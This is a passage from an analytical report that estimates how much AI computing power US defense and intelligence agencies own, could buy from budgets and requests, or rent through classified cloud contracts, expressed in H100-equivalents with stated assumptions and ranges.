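The two largest existing machines are Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, third and fourth on the TOP500. Frontier is commonly reported to have about 37,600 of AMD's MI250X accelerators. According to AMD, an MI250X performs 383 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of the H100's figure, so Frontier comes to about 7,000 H100e. Aurora has about 64,000 Intel GPUs. Assuming each equals 0.85 H100e, Aurora comes to about 54,000 H100e, more than El Capitan. Including these two machines would roughly double the disclosed total.

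The new machines are designed with AI in mind. Argonne National Laboratory has announced Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. Equinox is expected to be delivered in 2026. If each GPU provides 2 to 2.5 H100e, Equinox would have 20,000 to 25,000 H100e and Solstice 200,000 to 250,000. Solstice would be a frontier-scale cluster, with about four times the compute of all the machines in the table above combined.

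Solstice may take a while to arrive. In July 2026, Argonne was still asking companies how they might help build and finance a center with 100,000 GPUs (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The laboratory expects private investors to pay for most of the center, which needs at least $6 billion in the first 18 months. The site, the number of GPUs and Nvidia's involvement all match Solstice, so this could be the same project under another name, and including both could count the same chips twice. If investors own the hardware, it might not count as government-owned compute.

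Oak Ridge is due to get two more AI machines, Lux and Discovery, according to Executive Gov's *DOE Partners With AMD, HPE to Build 2 AI Supercomputers at ORNL*. They can't be added to the total until chip counts are available.

| Machines included | H100e | Share of 40 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon program and weapons laboratories | 55,000 | 0.14% |
| With Frontier and Aurora | about 116,000 | 0.3% |
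| With Equinox as well | about 140,000 | 0.35% |
| With a 100,000-GPU center as well | 340,000 to 390,000 | 0.85% to 1% |

The share in the last row is too high because it compares a future machine with today's world total. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the center opens in two years, the share would be below 0.2 percent.

### What the public record leaves out

American intelligence agencies publish no chip counts, so the table includes no machines from the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA). This is probably the table's largest gap. The NSA has long bought very large computers, and the public evidence on what it owns now comes mainly from budgets.

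The Pentagon program, HPCMP, has undisclosed machines too. It mentions "other restricted-access systems" at its Air Force center without describing them. Its Navy center had six supercomputers in 2023, but the later public list shows only two. Some of the other four were probably old machines awaiting replacement, but some may have been classified.

There are two rough ways to check how much the program could be hiding. The first uses its total speed. After its purchases for fiscal year 2022, the program put its combined capacity at 118 petaflops, or 118 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second. Machines with published ratings account for about 65 of those. If MI300As supplied all of the remaining 53 petaflops, there would be about 860 of them, or roughly 850 H100e. The true number was presumably lower, because the remainder also includes Jean, Kay, SCOUT and various older systems. This check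 is of little use for purchases since then, and it would miss chips such as the Blackwell Ultra, which are fast at 8-bit operations but slow at 64-bit ones.

The second check uses contracts. Data Center Dynamics' *US Department of Defense seeking proposals for supercomputer upgrades* describes a set of purchasing agreements for the program, worth up to $369.75 million and running from 2021 to October 2026. Earlier contracts indicate how much AI compute such sums typically buy. The Army paid Liqid $32 million for machines with 360 A100s. MeriTalk reported contracts worth $68 million with Penguin Computing for Navy and Air Force systems, apparently Nautilus and Raider, which together have 256 A100s for AI work. These contracts bought only about 194 H100e for $100 million, because most of the money went to CPUs, storage and support. At the same rate, $369.75 million would buy about 700 H100e.

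Even if the program had spent the whole amount on H100s at $34,000 each, it would have bought fewer than 11,000. Newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, so it could have bought more computing power than that, but it is very unlikely to have bought an undisclosed machine on the scale of El Capitan through these agreements. Neither check covers the intelligence agencies, clusters that companies run for the government, or the government-owned data centers now being planned.

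The Pentagon may also be publishing less about its AI work. In autumn 2026, the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office had removed basic details about its priorities and structure from its website. The leadership page now names only the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Former officials and other experts urged the department to publish more.

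The missing details concern people and organization, not chips, so the numbers in the table stay the same. Future estimates could be harder, though, because outsiders often need to know which office runs a program to connect its budget to a machine. HPCMP is a separate program, managed by the Army Corps of Engineers' research center, and Vincent's article reports no change to its hardware lists.

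### The disclosed subtotal

The Pentagon program and the weapons laboratories together have about 55,000 H100e in disclosed machines, with a reasonable range of 49,000 to 60,000. The low end uses El Capitan's debut count and leaves out Tuolumne and the two Air Force systems that may not be running yet. The high end adds the Monterey rack. It also adds about 1,300 H100e for Livermore's older Sierra and Lassen computers, which may still be in use, and, as a judgment call, 3,000 H100e for service clusters that the count may have missed.

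The disclosed machines make up between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the 30 to 50 million H100e sold worldwide. Excluding the weapons laboratories' machines leaves only the Pentagon program's 450 H100e, or about 0.001 percent.

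## What US defense budgets could buy

Under generous assumptions, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could have bought about 500,000 H100e with the money they had through fiscal year 2026, though about 130,000 is more plausible. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for another $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, enough for very roughly a million H100e. Congress had not provided the money by late November 2026, and most of it now looks unlikely to arrive.

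### From dollars to H100e

A budget doesn't show what an agency owns, but it limits what the agency can have bought:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{budget} \times \text{part spent on AI computing}}{\text{all-in cost per H100e}}$$

The all-in cost covers the chips, the servers and network around them, the building, and its power supply. Spending on buildings therefore has to count as spending on computing. Subtracting it from the budget but leaving it in the cost would count the buildings twice.

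The H100's launch price of about $34,000 is out of date and excludes servers and buildings. The center that Argonne wants to build gives a rough idea of current costs. At $6 billion for 100,000 GPUs, it would cost $60,000 per GPU, or $24,000 to $30,000 per H100e if each GPU equals 2 to 2.5 H100e. The final cost could be higher, because Argonne expects to need at least $6 billion in the first 18 months.

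Spending by the hyperscalers gives a second estimate of the cost per H100e. According to forecasts from early 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned about $700 billion of capital spending for the year. The growth rates used for the world total imply that chip designers will sell about 29 million H100e in 2026. If the hyperscalers buy 71 percent of them, or about 21 million, they will spend roughly $33,000 on each. The true cost is probably lower, since the $700 billion also pays for ordinary servers, warehouses, and buildings meant for later chips.

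An assumed cost of $40,000 per H100e leaves some room for secure buildings and smaller orders. The low case is $25,000, close to the Argonne figure, and the high case is $60,000, which might be realistic for small, hardened sites.

Electricity has a modest effect on the result. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU and an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one GPU continuously for a year costs about $1,000. Five years of electricity would add about an eighth to a cost of $40,000 per GPU.

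### What agencies could have bought by September 2026

The world total of 40 million H100e is as of September 30, 2026, the day fiscal 2026 ended. Spending before fiscal 2023 adds little to the stock, because an A100 from those years equals only about 0.3 H100e. The budgets to convert into compute are therefore those for fiscal 2023 through 2026.

The government publishes only two intelligence budget totals a year, one for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, and one for the Military Intelligence Program. Together they came to about $100 billion in fiscal 2023 and $106 billion in fiscal 2024. If we assume $110 billion for each of the next two years, the four-year total is about $425 billion. Much of this goes to satellites and salaries, and the published totals don't show how much is left for computers.

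The Pentagon's unclassified budget for information technology and cybersecurity is roughly $60 billion a year, or $240 billion over four years. Most of that pays for things like office software, networks and support staff.

We can only guess how much of the Pentagon's technology budget goes to AI computing, but its AI requests offer some guidance. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, or 3 percent of the technology budget. That money also had to pay for research, software and staff, so 3 percent is a generous upper estimate for AI hardware. The central estimate, 1 percent, would be $600 million a year.

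There is no equivalent figure for the intelligence agencies. If they spent 3 percent of their budget on AI computing, that would have been about $3.2 billion a year. The $9 billion chip request for the CIA and the NSA is almost three times as large, which suggests that the agencies had not been buying on that scale before. This is weak evidence, since an agency that already had many chips might also want more.

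Most of these purchases would have been at H100-generation prices, so the table uses $40,000 to $60,000 instead of the lower current costs.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part spent on AI computing (assumed) | 0.25% | 1% | 3% |
| All-in cost per H100e (assumed) | $60,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| From intelligence budgets, $425 billion | 18,000 | 85,000 | 319,000 |
| From Pentagon technology budgets, $240 billion | 10,000 | 48,000 | 180,000 |
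| **Total H100e** | **28,000** | **133,000** | **499,000** |
| Share of 40 million H100e | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

These figures exclude the weapons laboratories' 54,800 H100e, because the Energy Department pays for those machines. Including them gives about 83,000, 190,000 and 550,000 H100e, or 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4 percent of the world total.

The true figure could exceed the high case, since an intelligence agency could in principle spend more than 3 percent of its budget on AI chips. But the high case already combines the highest assumed spending with the lowest assumed cost, and it counts all of the money as hardware purchases, though some may have gone to cloud services. The central case is given to three digits but is much less certain than that. Doubling the assumed 1 percent share would double the result, and no public evidence rules out a 2 percent share.

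### Why budget lines for AI are a poor guide

Adding up the Pentagon's actual spending on AI hardware would be better, but the department has struggled to list that spending even for itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified activities. The Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans also lacked full descriptions of resources and investments. Officials told the auditors that later phases of the inventory would fix the gaps.

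The Pentagon has fixed this only in part. GAO had recommended a roadmap for completing the inventory and its budget data, and it closed that recommendation after the department gave the White House budget office a high-level roadmap with completion dates. That doesn't show that the department finished the inventory. By the time of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Pentagon could show auditors a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Unlike most federal agencies, it isn't required to keep or publish an inventory of its AI uses. Even a public list would help little in estimating compute, because one activity might use a single server and another a whole data center.

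Adding up only research and procurement lines would also miss the large amount of AI that the military pays for from its operating accounts, including any computing bundled with the software. These accounts mostly cover recurring costs such as training, fuel and maintenance, but they also fund most of the software that military commands use for planning, according to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells such software and would gain from the extra funding the article calls for, but the description of the accounts doesn't depend on that argument.

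Broad budget labels can also make AI spending look too large. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", but more than half of that is for drones and defenses against them. Supercomputing contracts are similarly misleading, since the Pentagon's deals with Liqid and Penguin Computing work out to more than $500,000 per H100e.

### The $46.0 billion request

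In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The request is for far more AI computing than the Pentagon had ever bought openly, and it exceeds the $42 billion that the Senate's draft spending bill would provide for shipbuilding.

To justify the request, the Pentagon described its GPU clusters as fragmented, disconnected and bought ad hoc, and called this approach "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". The department instead wants government-owned infrastructure that the armed services and other agencies can share.

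That criticism implies that the Pentagon now has GPU clusters beyond the few machines in its supercomputing program, though it doesn't show how many. The department probably doesn't have a frontier-scale cluster, because if it did, it would have less reason to complain about scattered purchases. The criticism provides little evidence about the CIA's or the NSA's compute.

The money would pay for a "strategic training core", regional computing centers inside and outside the continental United States, and mobile computing units in containers for use closer to the fighting. The plan also places operations alongside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in each region or field. The mobile units would presumably run already trained models. The training core matters more for a declaration rule because it could become a single large cluster.

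Some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and operate. Chips there would count as dedicated compute, not owned compute, despite the word "sovereign" in the program's name.

### Three figures for one program

Press reports gave different amounts for the program. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* described a $29.5 billion plan called the AI Arsenal, while Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reported $4.2 billion. The line items at the end of the budget overview show that both amounts are parts of the $46.0 billion.

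| Budget line | Organization | Kind of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Equipment, OSD | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| **Total** | | | **$46.0 billion** |

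Defence Blog took its figure from the Pentagon's list of procurement programs, which shows the $4.2 billion on its own line but puts the much larger AI Arsenal under the generic name "Major Equipment, OSD". The list also leaves out the $12.3 billion of operating money. A careful reader who searched it for the program's name would therefore have found less than a tenth of the request.

DefenseScoop reported that the $29.5 billion would pay for hardened data centers at several sites and a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers to fill them. The buildings would have SCIF accreditation, the government's approval for handling its most sensitive intelligence. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government, so some of the chips might do civilian work. If a military exemption applied to whole facilities, even the chips doing civilian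 work would go undeclared.

DefenseScoop also reported that the money would help set up a National Security Investment Fund. The budget overview lists $1.0 billion for that fund as a separate entry under the same line, so it doesn't appear to reduce the $29.5 billion.

Two smaller requests might also include some computing: $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects meant to speed up the use of AI. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $2.9 billion on computing, it would get only about 73,000 H100e at $40,000 each.

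### What the request would buy

At $40,000 per H100e, $46.0 billion would buy 1.15 million H100e. This estimate is probably too high, because it includes all $12.3 billion of operating money, which is more likely to pay for staff, electricity, support and services than for hardware. The procurement money is a better basis for the central case, although it would also have to cover networks and mobile units.

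| Case | Money spent on AI computing (assumed) | Cost per H100e (assumed) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Half of the procurement money, $16.9 billion | $60,000 | 280,000 |
| Central | All of the procurement money, $33.7 billion | $40,000 | 840,000 |
| High | The whole request, $46.0 billion | $25,000 | 1.84 million |

The central case is about 15 times the compute of all the military machines the US government has disclosed. It is less than SpaceX has at Colossus 2 alone, and the Pentagon would spread it over many sites. A training core would need about an eighth of the central case's compute to reach the frontier-scale threshold.

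At the same three costs, the $9 billion CIA and NSA request would buy another 150,000, 225,000 or 360,000 H100e if all of it went to chips and their data centers. It is unclear whether any of that money overlaps with the Pentagon's request, which also mentions investment shared between agencies.

The $46.0 billion is modest by AI industry standards, at about 6.6 percent of the roughly $700 billion that the five hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026, or a little over three weeks of their spending. Because companies revise their forecasts during the year, 6 to 8 percent is a safer range. The procurement money alone is about 5 percent. The comparison also somewhat overstates the Pentagon's relative position, because the hyperscalers had been spending heavily for years, while the Sovereign AI Infrastructure procurement line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026.

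### What Congress has done

The Pentagon put the whole $46.0 billion in the riskier part of its fiscal 2027 budget request, the $350 billion in mandatory money. That money depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The other $1.1 trillion or so was discretionary money, which Congress provides through annual spending bills. The request totaled $1.45 trillion, 44 percent more than Congress had provided for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department wanted to use the mandatory money for one-time increases and to have more flexibility over when to commit the funds.

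Republican control of Congress should have made reconciliation easier, but Senate appropriators were already playing down its chances in June, as Novelly reported in *‘A terrible risk’* (2026). The November midterm elections made it even less likely. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) described the bill as probably off the table and reported that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap on defense spending.

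The committee's current chair, the Republican Mike Rogers, said more bluntly that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He added that a smaller bill, if still possible, would have to deal with the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. That would leave little money for data centers.

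On November 16, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft of the regular spending bill for fiscal 2027, which moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the annual budget. Of that money, $40.6 billion would go to new multiyear contracts for munitions, $9.4 billion to the Golden Dome missile-defense program, and $5.7 billion to the F-35 fighter, according to *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill.

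If all of the munitions money is part of the transfer, these three items take up about $56 billion and leave about $13 billion for everything else. That assumption is reasonable because the administration had requested $43.4 billion in mandatory money for such contracts. So at most a little over a quarter of the $46.0 billion could have moved into the regular budget. The real amount is probably much smaller, because the remainder also had to cover drones and other programs, and it is unclear whether any of it went to AI infrastructure. Even the full $13 billion would buy only about 325,000 H100e at $40,000 each.

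In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also argued more generally that long-term defense programs need steady annual funding and that one-time money weakens the signal to industry. This applies to data centers as well as missiles. A cluster needs staff and electricity every year, and its owner has to replace the chips after several years to keep up.

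A stopgap spending bill would not fund the request either. Such bills usually continue the previous year's discretionary funding, and the new AI infrastructure line had none. The committee noted that stopgap bills also don't extend programs funded through reconciliation.

In June, the White House sent Congress an emergency request for $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defense, mainly because of the war with Iran. Lackey found no dedicated money for AI software in it. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details of what that would buy.

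Lawmakers added language to the House's defense spending bill that would require scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations, as Picon reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026). This could slow construction on bases, including at sites where companies rather than the Pentagon would own the chips.

Congress had not passed the annual defense authorization act by early September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Senate committee's November summary still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, which suggests it was not yet law. An authorization act mainly sets policy and approves programs, so the Pentagon would still need an appropriation or a reconciliation bill to pay for the chips.

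A late agreement could still fund part of the plan, but the chips would take time to arrive. The Senate committee noted that almost a year after Congress passed its 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defense money in it. New data centers would also take time to build, so little of the computing power bought with a fiscal 2027 appropriation would be running before 2028. By then each dollar should buy more computing power than it does today, though the world's total will also have grown.

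## Commercial compute set aside for classified work

An agency that can't wait for Congress to fund new data centers can rent AI chips from cloud companies. For unclassified work, it can use much the same cloud services as any business. Classified data may go only on government-approved networks, so cloud companies run separate data centers for secret and top-secret work. No company appears to have published how many AI chips these data centers contain.

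### Which company hardware is dedicated

The Pentagon rates cloud services by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

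Amazon runs separate regions, or groups of data centers, for secret and top-secret work. It opened its first top-secret region in 2014 and its first secret region in 2017, and has since added a second of each. Amazon lists the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, civilian federal agencies and defense contractors as customers of its Secret Cloud. The civilian agencies presumably account for little of the demand, so the estimate treats these regions as dedicated to military and intelligence work.

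Contractors used to need their own secure computers for classified programs, but in June 2026 Amazon announced that they could run this work in isolated environments on its secret infrastructure. Northrop Grumman is the first to do so. This report counts these chips as dedicated because they are reserved for classified work, but it would list a contractor's own cluster as a doubtful case.

Companies can also bring hardware to the user. Amazon and the weapons company Anduril have a venture to supply mobile data centers for use near the front line (Novelly, *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*, 2026). This hardware counts as dedicated compute if the company keeps it and as owned compute if the government buys it. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) operates its own cloud, Stratus, and ten data centers (Perez, *DISA reports growth in JWCC cloud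 orders*). Any accelerators the agency owns there count as owned compute, even though the service resembles a commercial cloud.

Unclassified work mostly runs on shared compute. AWS GovCloud, for example, is a separate set of regions for government work, but its customers go well beyond defense. In October, AWS (2026) invited civilian agencies, national laboratories and universities to reserve some of its new GovCloud capacity. Ordinary commercial data centers may matter to the military too. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in a lawsuit over pollution from AI data centers in Mississippi, the Justice Department argued that national security required the centers. We can't tell from that argument how much of their capacity serves defense.

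### What the cloud contracts could rent

The Pentagon buys much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The contract has a ceiling of $9 billion. In 2026, an official at the Defense Information Systems Agency told MeriTalk that the department had placed 205 orders with a lifetime value of just over $7.2 billion.

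The government has obligated, or legally committed, much less so far. Contract data in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) show about $1 billion in obligations, with 55 percent going to Amazon and 28 percent to Microsoft. Lifetime values are probably higher because they include later years that agencies have yet to fund. The public data may also miss recent or classified orders. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) notes that the Pentagon delays award details by up to 90 days for security reasons.

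Only part of this spending is for classified work. In 2025, when orders stood at $2.7 billion, a Pentagon official said about 50 percent was for unclassified work, 30 percent for classified and 10 percent for top-secret, with the remaining 10 percent unexplained (MeriTalk, 2025). The same official said there was "a lot more out there" in cloud spending outside the contract. One example is the Air Force's Cloud One program, for which Amazon won a $581 million award, listed in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*.

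The intelligence agencies have their own contract, called C2E. In November 2020, the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders from 17 agencies over 15 years, as Washington Technology reported in *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020). Procurement documents put its value at "tens of billions" of dollars, but the CIA never disclosed a ceiling. The previous contract, which Amazon held alone, was worth $600 million, according to C4ISRNET's *CIA awards intel community's cloud contract to several vendors* (2020).

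To convert these sums into chips, we assume that renting one H100e costs $20,000 a year, or about $2.30 an hour. The result depends mainly on how much of each cloud bill goes to accelerators rather than to ordinary servers, storage, databases and software.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWCC, classified work, per year | $107 million | $576 million | $576 million |
| C2E, per year | $1.3 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
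| Part spent on accelerators (assumed) | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| **H100e rented** | **7,000** | **26,000** | **114,000** |

The first row is based on 40 percent of annual spending, which is the $1 billion of obligations spread over three and three-quarter years in the low case and the $7.2 billion spread over an assumed five years in the other two. In the second row, "tens of billions" is taken to mean $20 billion, $30 billion or $60 billion over 15 years.

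C2E is by far the largest item in every column, and its value is the least certain input. "Tens of billions" is what agencies might spend under the contract, and they may have spent far less. At the old contract's pace of roughly $60 million a year, they could rent only 3,000 H100e, even if they spent nothing on storage or software.

### What companies have announced

Amazon has published the largest figure for government AI capacity. In autumn 2025, it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity to its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. Construction was due to begin in 2026.

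Two rough conversions give similar results. If the new sites matched the 860 H100e per megawatt at Stargate Abilene, 1,300 megawatts would support about 1.1 million H100e. At $40,000 per H100e, the central cost used in the estimate for the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request, $50 billion would buy 1.25 million. Both figures assume that all the power or money goes to AI accelerators, but Amazon also plans conventional supercomputing. Newer chips, however, should deliver more computing power per megawatt.

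Amazon has not published how the 1.3 gigawatts will divide among the three kinds of region. If a third went to the Secret and Top Secret regions, the plan would add roughly 370,000 H100e of dedicated compute, and the rest would be shared. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, even the full 1.1 million H100e would be about 0.4 percent of it in two years.

In the announcement, Amazon called the expansion the first infrastructure purpose-built for government AI and high-performance computing, so its older classified regions probably contain mostly ordinary servers, with accelerators added later.

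Congress doesn't have to pay for the construction of Amazon's sites, as it does for the government-owned centers in the fiscal 2027 request, but agencies still need money to rent the chips. By October 2026, AWS was inviting customers to learn how to reserve "Supercomputing Pods" under the plan. The estimate for September 2026 leaves out the expansion because an invitation to reserve capacity doesn't show that the capacity is running.

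In July 2026, CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced a similar plan to offer CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centers with SCIF accreditation (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos would handle security approvals and connect the service to agencies' work. The companies have not published the plan's size, and they said that deployment would depend on mission requirements and federal appropriations. If CoreWeave devoted 1 percent of the 781,000 H100e it had running at the end of 2025, agencies would get about 7,800 H100e.

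Constantin (2026) argues in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint on classified compute is clearance rather than chips. That is plausible for a company with a large commercial fleet, because CoreWeave can't simply let an intelligence agency use spare chips in an ordinary data center.

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies are even harder to convert into an amount of hardware, because the Pentagon did not disclose payments, delivery dates or chip counts. It announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details.

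Some of this work is already running. Before the agreements, the Maven Smart System used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks. A dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use led the Pentagon to replace Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and Maven's users were trying ChatGPT and Grok. Replacing a model doesn't necessarily require new chips, since the old and new models can often run on the same servers.

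| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions | Operating | None |
| Amazon's government AI expansion | Construction due to start in 2026 | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts, including GovCloud |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | Planned | None |
| Eight-company agreements | Partly in use | None |
| Amazon cloud for the nuclear weapons agency | Authorized for secret nuclear data in mid-2026 | None |
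| Successor to JWCC | Award expected in summer 2027 | $21.6 billion ceiling over up to ten years |

Additional dedicated compute may also replace computers that agencies own. Amazon is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 if they move work to its cloud, and says that many workloads have yet to move. These moves would reduce owned compute and increase dedicated compute without necessarily changing the military total.

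### An estimate from tokens

The number of chips agencies have can also be estimated from the amount of work they do, which for language models can be measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In May 2026, Cameron Stanley reported that "agentic workflows", in which models carry out tasks with several steps, used 894 million tokens a day (DefenseScoop, *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*). He was talking about Maven's use in the war with Iran, so the number probably doesn't cover the whole department.

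Spread evenly over a day, 894 million tokens is about 10,350 a second. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed how many tokens each of its chips handles, but a standard approximation gives a plausible figure. A model needs about two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that it uses for that token:

$$\text{tokens per second} \approx \frac{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{fraction achieved}}{2 \times \text{active parameters}}$$

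An H100 generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it is cautious to assume that it reaches 5 percent of its peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. With an assumed 200 billion active parameters, the formula gives about 250 tokens a second per H100. Generating 10,350 tokens a second would therefore take only about 40 H100e, or five eight-chip servers.

A throughput of 100 tokens a second would raise the estimate to about 100 H100e, and 1,000 tokens a second would lower it to 10. The lower estimate may be closer for agents because they usually read much more text than they write, and a chip can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one after another.

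This is far too low as an estimate of all dedicated compute. A military needs enough chips for its busiest hour, plus spare capacity in case a site fails. It also can't freely move work among its secret, top-secret and more restricted networks. The multipliers below are assumptions, but they show how quickly the number can grow.

| What the estimate includes | Multiplier (assumed) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
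| Reported tokens at an even pace | | 40 |
| Peak load | 5 | 200 |
| A second site as backup | 2 | 400 |
| Other classified systems, including intelligence agencies' | 10 | 4,000 |
| Image analysis, model training and other work | 3 | 12,000 |

With the same multipliers, a throughput of 1,000 tokens a second gives about 3,000 H100e, and 100 tokens a second gives about 31,000. The tenfold allowance for other systems is the weakest step, because nobody outside the government knows how Maven compares with the NSA's systems.

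The Pentagon's reported volume is tiny by commercial standards. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day, which is roughly 48,000 times the Pentagon's figure. Google's figure is also the older of the two.

Unclassified use is probably much larger than Maven's. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, runs at Level 5. An official cited in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026) said that 1.7 million people had used it by September 2026 and about 500,000 were using it almost daily. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a higher count within days, so the user numbers are approximate.

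If each of the 500,000 heavy users used 100,000 tokens a day, the total would be 50 billion tokens a day, or 56 times the Maven figure. At 250 tokens a second per H100e, that would take about 2,300 H100e if use were spread evenly over the day. These chips count as shared compute because the work is unclassified. But the Pentagon also plans to bring frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, and similar use there would require more dedicated chips.

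### Why a small stock can still be a bottleneck

Stanley called compute a bottleneck, yet a few dozen chips could handle the work he reported. His figure may leave out most of the demand. He also said that the department wanted more capacity "in every domain, in every classification level", and one classified network can remain short of compute while commercial chips elsewhere are idle.

Harper reported that in September Stanley said of the Pentagon, "We don't have the capacity", and added that the whole industry had the same problem. The department now wants to use smaller models where they are good enough. By September, the Army had already reinstated limits on AI tokens because troops had used up their allowances faster than expected (Hale, 2026, *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*). That may reflect a shortage of money more than of chips, since an allowance limits what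 the Army pays for.

These complaints are weak evidence against a very large classified reserve. If the Pentagon already had access to several hundred thousand dedicated H100e, its AI chief probably wouldn't worry this much about running models. But the intelligence agencies might have capacity they don't share, and officials who want a larger budget have a reason to stress shortages.

### Counting each chip once

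The hyperscalers own most of the dedicated chips, so Epoch AI's ownership data already count those chips. If the hyperscalers' share is still 71 percent, they own about 28.4 million of the world's 40 million H100e. If they reserve 30,000 H100e for classified work, that amount should move from their commercial compute to dedicated compute, leaving the world total at 40 million.

Adding the 30,000 to the world total would be a mistake, but it would change the total by less than 0.1 percent. Adding them to the budget estimate would be a more serious mistake, because it would raise the central case from 133,000 to 163,000 H100e and could count some chips twice. The 133,000 figure is based on using $6.65 billion of assumed spending to buy chips, but agencies may have spent some of that money on renting them.

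Renting 30,000 H100e for four years at $20,000 each per year would cost $2.4 billion. Subtracting that leaves $4.25 billion for purchases, enough for 85,000 H100e at $50,000 each, the central cost for purchases through fiscal 2026. Adding the 30,000 rented H100e brings the total to 115,000, almost a third less than the result of simple addition. This correction is rough because agencies would have rented fewer chips in the earlier years.

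The contracts also overlap. An agency might reach the same Amazon server through JWCC or C2E, and the model running on it might come from another company in the eight-company agreements. In GovCloud, AWS already offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through a single Amazon service. Assigning a separate cluster to each contract or model supplier would count some chips several times.

### The range for dedicated compute

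The contract method gives 7,000 to 114,000 H100e, with a central value of 26,000. The token method gives 3,000 to 31,000, with a central value of 12,000. A reasonable range for dedicated American compute in September 2026 is 5,000 to 150,000 H100e, or about 0.01 to 0.4 percent of the world total. The high end and the working figure of 30,000 H100e, which is somewhat above both central values, allow for cloud contracts outside JWCC and C2E.

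Even 150,000 H100e would probably not form a frontier-scale cluster, because Amazon alone would split its share across at least four classified regions. This is an inference from how the regions are organized, since no company has published the capacity of any individual region.

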